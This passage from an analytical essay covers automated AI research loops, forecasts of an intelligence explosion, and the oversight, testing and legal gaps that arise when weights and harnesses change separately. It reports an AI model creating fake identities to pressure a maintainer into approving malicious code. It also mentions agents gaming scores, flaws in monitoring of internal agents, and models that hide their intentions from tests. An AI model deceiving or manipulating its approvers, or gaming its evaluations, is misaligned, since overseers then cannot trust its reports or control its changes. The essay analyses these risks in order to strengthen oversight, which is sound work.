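| Company target | OpenAI | An automated AI researcher | 2028 |

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, based the forecast on public information and described it as reluctant. According to online notes on *Import AI 455* (2026), he puts the chance of automation in 2027 at 30 percent. The notes list two main trends. The best SWE-bench score rose from 2 percent in 2023 to 93.9 percent, and the length of tasks models can complete rose from 30 seconds in 2022 to 12 hours. Clark told Axios in *Behind the Curtain* (2026) that the pace would, if anything, increase.

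These trends are good evidence that AI will do more of the engineering, but weaker evidence that it will choose research goals, because every SWE-bench task comes with a known fault and a test. OpenAI's target is also vague. An "automated AI researcher" could be anything from a tireless assistant to a system that needs no people, so the company could meet its target without anything like the event Clark describes.

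The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had expected superintelligence to take at least most of a decade. He now expects AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030, mainly because of progress in mathematics. Models went from struggling with school competitions in 2024 to solving a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours in 2026. They did so without being able to pose deep new questions. Patel thinks AI research needs that ability even less than mathematics does, because an AI company mostly wants to know whether a training method works, while mathematicians want to understand why something is true.

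One objection is that somebody has to decide what "works" means. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), the critic Cindy Wu argues that defining measures that can't be gamed is most of the job. Patel replies that several good measures already exist, such as a model's error on unseen text or how fast it learns an unfamiliar video game. Patel also reports a study of training data and architectures from 2019 to 2026, in which better data explained more of the progress than better architectures. The data had improved mainly through filtering and synthetic text, which machine learning researchers work on without expertise in other fields.

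ASI-Evolve's results fit this account, since its search for cleaning rules found large gains from simple ideas. The evidence on score gaming fits Wu's objection better, because agents have repeatedly raised scores without improving what the scores were meant to measure. An unfamiliar game also no longer works as a new test once a loop has used it a thousand times.

Erdil's main doubt concerns compute. For software alone to cause an explosion, AI would have to use a fixed pool of chips and real-world data so much more efficiently that progress kept accelerating over many factors of ten. Erdil puts the chance of this at 10 to 20 percent over the next three years, and his median date for full automation is 2040. Kokotajlo thinks full automation of AI research is slightly more likely than not to happen in 2027, and that weaknesses such as models' need for large amounts of data would then disappear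 fairly quickly.

In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, Lambert (2026) accepts much of the evidence for acceleration but draws a different conclusion. Lambert expects models to become superhuman at the engineering behind large training runs within a few years, which would make experiments much easier without making the resulting models different in kind. On this view, good ideas become more valuable as they become easier to carry out.

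The most dramatic forecast extrapolates from the recent speed-up. Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive projection reaches superintelligence within a year. In the growth model, this requires a to stay above b throughout, and one doubling of the pace is weak evidence about whether it will, since compute was increasing at the same time. But it would be just as hasty to rule the forecast out. In August 2025, according to Cunningham and colleagues, superforecasters and AI experts gave only an 8 to 20 percent chance that the growth of effective compute (training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) would triple by 2029.

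### What joint loops could settle

*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* argues for testing these disagreements directly, and joint loops are small enough to make this affordable. Swap tests could measure how much work each successive version of a loop needs to produce an improvement of the same size. *From Grind to Grasp* calls a reduction in that work "recursive gain". Patel and Kokotajlo should expect the work to keep falling over many rounds, even as the easy improvements run out. If it falls once and then levels off, a growth spurt is the better description.

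The series would have to be fairly long to show whether doublings are getting faster or slower. If each doubling took 93 percent as long as the last, the fourth would take 81 percent as long as the first, compared with 123 percent if each took 107 percent as long as the last. It would be easy to miss this difference with only a few noisy runs.

Researchers could test Erdil's doubt by giving a loop ten times as many agents but no more compute for training experiments. The loop should progress about 3.5 times as fast if Greenblatt's formula is right, but hardly any faster if labour and experiments are useful only in fixed proportions. Cunningham and colleagues propose a similar experiment inside AI companies, with randomly assigned amounts of labour and compute, and suggest using AI labour because it costs less. Their cheapest version is a survey of research managers on how much more progress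 they would make with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both.

The loop's discoveries also need testing at several model sizes, but Karpathy's test covered only one larger size. If methods found in five-minute runs keep their compute-equivalent gain in models a thousand times larger, a shortage of chips is a much weaker objection to an explosion. If the gains shrink as models grow, or if the best methods help only in large runs, the number of full-size experiments that can be run will limit progress.

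Finally, the kinds of changes that win are evidence for either Lambert's view or Patel's. In InnovationEval, agents had a clear score and plenty of compute but did not invent a competitive method. If joint loops keep finding better settings, cleaner data and missing lines of code, Lambert's forecast looks right, and research becomes faster without changing much in kind. If a loop finds a new training method that outside researchers adopt because it works on their own models, that would be strong evidence for Patel, especially if the loop had not read about the method first.

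## Overseeing a system that changes in two places

However fast the loops turn out to be, somebody has to decide whether each new version of a system is safe to run. The usual evidence is a safety test of one combination of model weights and scaffolding. A loop can replace either one the next day, and the test result then describes a version no longer in use.

### How a passed test goes out of date

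Suppose a company tests whether its agent can break into a simulated corporate network. The attack has eight steps, and the agent succeeds at each one 75 percent of the time, so it completes the attack in 0.75<sup>8</sup>, or 10 percent, of its attempts. The company has set a limit of 20 percent, above which it must add safeguards before staff can use the system, so the agent passes.

A month later, a harness loop that works on office tasks adds a routine that tries another command when one fails. If the second try is as likely to succeed as the first, the agent gets through each step 93.75 percent of the time (1 − 0.25<sup>2</sup>). It then completes the whole attack in 60 percent of attempts, three times the limit. The weights have not changed, and the edit was not made for hacking.

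A real agent would probably gain less. If it fails because it doesn't know a technique, it will often fail again, and a failed attempt may set off an alarm. But small improvements compound in this way over any long task, so a modest edit can have a large effect on the long tasks that dangerous-capability tests use.

Testing each change separately doesn't solve the problem. Suppose that new training raises the success rate per step from 75 to 80 percent, and a more modest harness edit rescues one failed step in five. The four combinations complete the attack at these rates, in percent:

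| | Old weights | New weights |
|---|---|---|
| Old harness | 10.0 | 16.8 |
| New harness | 16.8 | 24.8 |

If one team tests the new weights in the old harness and another tests the new harness with the old weights, both will report a pass. Only a test of the new weights and new harness together shows that the system is over the limit.

Safeguards can also be outside the model's weights. Anthropic uses classifiers to filter out help with biological weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that these filters were missing from the contractor chats for eleven months, until April 2026. No research loop caused this, but an automated edit could also disconnect a filter. Tests run earlier, with the filter in place, would not detect the change.

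Testers can partly allow for later edits by using the best harness they can build and leaving a margin below the limit, but they rarely have much time to do this. When METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1's research abilities, it relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview. METR had ten business days of access for its own tests, which is long enough to run a harness search but not to anticipate months of edits by Anthropic's own loops.

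### What a reviewer would need

A reviewer first needs to know which system was running on a given day, so the record has to identify the weights, the harness, the tools and permissions, the filters and the computing budget for each task. A cryptographic hash, a short code that changes if any part of a file changes, can identify each component. Each test result should then refer to one exact combination of these components.

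The company also needs rules for when an old result no longer counts. The number of changed lines is a poor guide, because two lines of rounding code produced SIA's whole gain on the denoising task after harness edits had stalled. A more useful set of triggers might look like this:

| Change | Why the old result may not hold | Response |
|---|---|---|
| A new tool, permission or longer time limit | The system can do things the test didn't cover | Full retest before use |
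| New weights | Training can change behaviour on unrelated tasks | Short screening test, then a full one if scores move |
| An edited filter or monitor | A safeguard may no longer run | Test the safeguard in the live system |
| Many small edits | Each gain is minor but they add up | Full retest after a set number of edits |
| A restored older version | It may form a pair that nobody has tested | Check the record, and test if necessary |

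The screening test has to take little enough time and compute to run often. As with any evaluator, its tasks and results should also stay hidden from the loop.

Most research loops approve changes by a rule that keeps an edit if the score went up. A log should therefore record whether a rule, a model or a named person approved each change, and on what evidence. Even a person's approval is not always reliable. Bot Mutiny reports that, in a UK AI Security Institute test, Claude Mythos 5 created fake identities to pressure a real software maintainer to approve malicious code. Approvals therefore have to come from accounts that agents can't create or use, and the approver needs enough time to read the change.

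People can't study every proposal, but they may not have to. Weco's loop proposed 99 rewrites in eight days and kept seven, so one engineer could have read all seven. At a company that merges eight times as much code as it used to, people have to concentrate on fewer decisions. The most important are probably whether to give a loop new permissions, let it change its evaluator or approval rule, or let newly trained weights become the next editor. A person should also decide whether a system that has failed a screening test can stay in use.

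Some of these controls already exist. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) describes a review before internal deployment, reviews of proposed code changes, isolated test environments and monitoring of internal use. Such controls also need testing. Bot Mutiny reports that METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks examining how OpenAI monitors its internal agents and found vulnerabilities. OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected its production systems, but METR hasn't verified this.

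### Laws that count training compute

Harness edits don't add to a model's training compute, which is the main measure current laws use to decide which models they cover. California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, applies to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count towards that total, so a joint loop's weight updates raise it, though usually by very little. The law's strictest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, and the European Commission can also designate models below that threshold.

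A model above these limits stays covered whatever its harness, so for the largest companies the question is whether a new harness creates new duties. SB 53 requires a public report for each new frontier model and each substantially modified version. Large developers must explain in their published safety frameworks how they decide what counts as substantial, which gives them considerable discretion over whether a harness change qualifies.

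The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary way to comply with the AI Act, comes closer to what a reviewer needs. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to update their report on a model when its capabilities change materially. The code's examples of what can cause such a change include further training, access to more tools and more computing power at the time of use.

Firms that build on another company's model can fall outside the rules for model providers. Under guidelines the Commission published in July 2025, a firm generally takes on a provider's duties only if its modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Training a small adapter, as SIA did, would normally use far less than that, however much it changed what the system could do.

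SB 53 requires large developers to assess catastrophic risks from using their own models internally, including the risk that a model evades oversight. They must also send summaries of these assessments to California's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months.

The EU Act is less clear, because it exempts research, testing and development on a model before it goes on the market. On a broad reading, an internal research loop is development, so the Act doesn't apply. On a narrower reading, the exemption covers experiments on an unfinished product, but not a model that already does much of a company's daily work. The narrower reading is supported by the requirement that providers of models with systemic risk assess risks from development as well as use. But an explanatory recital supports the broad reading by excluding models that a company uses only for internal processes, as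 long as the use isn't essential to a product and doesn't affect people's rights.

The dispute matters most for models that a company never releases. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2* (2026) reports that Anthropic has an internal model more capable than Claude Mythos 5. The Next Web reports that the company has no plans to release it. On the broad reading, such a model would never lose its exemption, even if it helped build every later model.

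*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), proposes a law that would close much of this gap. Companies would have to assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using one internally, and the government could block either step. But the law would not clearly require a new assessment for an evolved harness around an existing model.

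### Thresholds for self-improvement

The large AI companies' safety frameworks define self-improvement by its effect on research. This definition suits loops that change both a model and its scaffolding, because faster research counts whether it comes from changes to the weights or to the scaffolding.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework sets two thresholds. A model reaches "High" if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a strong mid-career research engineer as an assistant would have in 2024. It reaches "Critical" if it can fully automate AI research. One sign would be that a new generation of models takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months in a row. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework has one threshold for AI that has made AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate, and another for AI that can do all the work of any Google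 team focused on improving AI, at about the same cost.

Anthropic changed its threshold in the August 2026 risk report, and its public discussion focuses on whether AI has doubled the speed of the company's research. This test is easier to apply than OpenAI's comparison with an assistant, but a company can measure a speed-up only after it has begun. OpenAI's "High" threshold could in principle give an earlier warning, because researchers can judge how much help they are getting before faster models appear.

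The rules for retesting matter as much as the thresholds. OpenAI's 2025 framework covers important new agents, even those used only internally, and changes in how a model is used that make an earlier safety report out of date. A major harness change could therefore trigger a review. Anthropic's 2024 policy called for a new assessment after six months' worth of fine-tuning and other improvements in getting results from a model. Such a rule covers small edits that add up, but six months is a long time for loops that rewrite an agent in eight days.

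### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic argued in its February 2026 risk report that there was very little risk that Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, would cause a catastrophe by automating research. Opus 4.6 had already reached the top of most autonomy tests, so the argument rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff, which METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* examines. According to Anthropic's system card for the model, the survey asked whether better scaffolding and tools could turn it into a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, and none of the 16 thought so. The question is sensible for a system whose scaffolding keeps changing, but the staff were guessing about changes that nobody had tried.

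In May, METR judged that the report didn't adequately support its own conclusion. Besides the weaknesses of the survey, Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". Anthropic had also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research well before it automated all of it. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, because of evidence from after the model's release. METR's tests had found the model incapable of research in key fields, and there were no public reports that it had automated one. A lack of public reports wouldn't be evidence of low risk for a model that stays inside the company.

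Outside reviews also depend on the terms a company sets. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the August report. Anthropic could have redacted the review or stopped its publication, but it did neither, and the reviewers didn't change any of their conclusions.

METR had much more access for its November review of the section on automated research. It agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models the company had on July 15 was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. The two findings are compatible because an early warning is useful only if it comes before the risk is high.

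Brinsa reports that Anthropic's private central estimate of the speed-up was just below 2, and that the company thought this was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative to the public than "less than two". Cotra, whom Mowshowitz quotes, goes further and thinks Anthropic has probably crossed its "dramatic acceleration" threshold.

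No available measurement is precise enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2. If a company waits until it is sure that it has crossed an early-warning threshold, the warning will come late. Acting once a crossing is plausible would be safer, though it would cause some false alarms.

The reviews are also slow compared with the loops. METR's verdict covered models as of July 15 but was published sixteen weeks later. Anthropic's report appeared a month after July 15, which Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, considers a long delay at the current pace. He adds that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's board, could have requested an outside review but hadn't. METR also didn't ask to try the unreleased models, according to Brinsa, so it couldn't check what they might do in a better harness.

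### A fourteen-day wait

Amodei's proposed law would also slow the loop directly. A company that had trained a much more capable model would have to wait an initial 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the capabilities of later models, and a government agency could extend the wait. Anthropic will try a voluntary 14-day wait after training each model that advances the frontier. Either wait would give testers some time with a new model before it was used to improve later ones.

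Eli Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gives estimates of the delay from the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress:

| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

These are medians of wide distributions. Anthropic has also delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, but in the AI Futures Project's model this postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. Lifland thinks that is a slight underestimate. One reason the waiting period has a larger effect is probably that it slows research after every new model, while the training delay happens once and lets other research continue.

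Amodei, however, calls the six-week delay "very substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). He is judging the delay by how far it sets Anthropic back against its competitors, whereas Lifland is judging it by how much it postpones dangerous AI, so both assessments could be right.

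Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calculates that waiting 14 days at each generation of models would delay AI that nobody can stop by 6 × 14 = 84 days, assuming that such AI is six generations away and that no progress happens during the waits. Häggström considers even this figure optimistic and the offer of 14-day waits hopelessly inadequate.

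The waiting period starts when a company finishes training a new model, which leaves a gap for joint loops. A harness loop could make last month's model a far better researcher without starting a new waiting period. If a loop updates the weights every night, no single update might count as an advance. Lifland's estimates for the longer wait assume that the rule covers every incremental improvement, an assumption he calls generous.

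A rule covering both weights and harness could start a waiting period whenever any combination of the two beats the company's previous best by a set margin on a fixed test. The rule would be hard to evade with small edits, provided the margin applied to the total gain since the last wait. It would also repeatedly interrupt a productive loop. People who want to slow the loops will see these interruptions as the purpose of the rule, while a company will see them as halting ordinary software maintenance.

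Lifland sees more promise than Amodei does in capping the compute that companies use for AI research. A cap would apply to both training runs and harness searches, so nobody would have to decide which edits amount to a new model. But it would encourage companies to favour whichever kind of change improves the system most per unit of compute, which may often be harness work.

### Halting, pacing, disclosing or carrying on

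Lifland would go further than either measure and pause AI research and development as soon as possible. The United States would then try to negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused and raced ahead, the United States should resume development as slowly as it could without losing its lead. He thinks a domestic slowdown can't be enough, because making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than America's lead over China. Häggström thinks a company on course to destroy the world should stop, regardless of what its competitors do.

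Amodei replies that a pause is neither feasible nor desirable. He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are too great to give up, and that it is possible to build AI safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. The main disagreement is about how long it will take to solve the safety problems. Pacing could provide enough time if they take another year or two of careful work, but if they take ten, a wait of 60 or 90 days per model is far too short, and so is any slowdown that one country can sustain by itself.

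Amodei had already called for slower capability gains in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), so that work on preventing risks could keep up. Goertzel (2026) reports in *The Depth-Psychology of Dario's Precalculatedly Abortive "AI Slowdown"* that the heads of several rival companies supported Amodei, though the White House pushed back. Karpf (2026) objects in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that companies can't be relied on to restrain themselves. Amodei compares METR's monitoring to bank supervision, but bank supervisors are effective because the government can impose serious penalties. This is a good objection to voluntary pacing, though Amodei's later proposal to let the government block training and internal use partly answers it.

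Disclosure requires less agreement about the danger, since people who expect an explosion and people who expect a plateau can use the same data. The AI Security Institute takes this approach in its November 30 primer, which sets out actions developers could take and evidence that would help governments and the public keep track. The institute points out that the more of the work AI systems do, the more each generation shapes the next. CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, which reports on a July 2025 expert workshop, also looks for evidence that could resolve disagreements about how far automation will go.

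For joint loops, the most useful disclosures would include how often the model and the scaffolding each change, how many changes a person approved, and how long ago anyone tested the current combination. None of these figures would reveal a training method, so Anthropic's reason for redacting METR's evidence wouldn't apply to them. Disclosure alone doesn't slow anything down, though, and the public may learn about a dangerous system only after the company has used it for months.

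There is also a reasonable case for treating most of this work as ordinary engineering. Amodei notes that companies have used AI for years to speed up calculations on their chips and to write code that filters data. A faster routine that gives the same answers is no more dangerous because an agent wrote it, and reviewing every small change for safety would waste reviewers' time. Existing law also provides some protection. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei's argument that companies should remain liable for harm when they fail to take reasonable care, even if they have complied with AI regulation. Amodei and Mowshowitz both think liability is not enough without regulation.

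Ordinary engineering is hard to distinguish from true self-improvement. In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, Krystal Jackson asks how to tell them apart and which arrangements need stronger safeguards. What the system can do after an edit, and whether its output feeds into the next improver, is a better test than the kind of edit. The retry routine that tripled the permitted rate of successful attacks was an ordinary edit. By this test, most edits to an invoice reader need no outside attention, but an edit to the agent that trains a company's next model might.

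### The same loops for safety research

Halting research loops would also halt some work that makes AI safer. Agents have already reduced ten known alignment failures in small models, and the same loop could search for better monitors or for weaknesses in a harness. Amodei expects AI systems to be among the best tools for defending against AI that is built carelessly or used maliciously. Anthropic's waiting period allows this work because it restricts only research aimed at improving the capabilities of future models, so safety researchers could have a new model to themselves for two weeks.

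The boundary may be hard to enforce in practice. A training method that makes a model follow instructions more honestly may also make it a more useful engineer, and a loop that makes monitors cheaper lets a company run more agents. The alignment agents also had public benchmarks to work with. A model that hides its intentions may do well on every test the loop uses, so the loop could appear to succeed while the problem remained. Lifland doubts that we are within a year or two of knowing how to align superintelligent AI, even with AI's help, and calls the companies' plans for using that help "nebulous".

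Even if AI speeds up model development and safety research equally, safeguards may not be ready in time, because some safety work depends on people. Suppose a company takes twelve months to develop its next model and prepares safeguards over the same period. Four months of the safety work are human review that AI can't speed up. If research loops double the speed of everything else, the model is ready after six months and the safeguards after eight. The company then has to hold the model back for two months or run it without finished safeguards.
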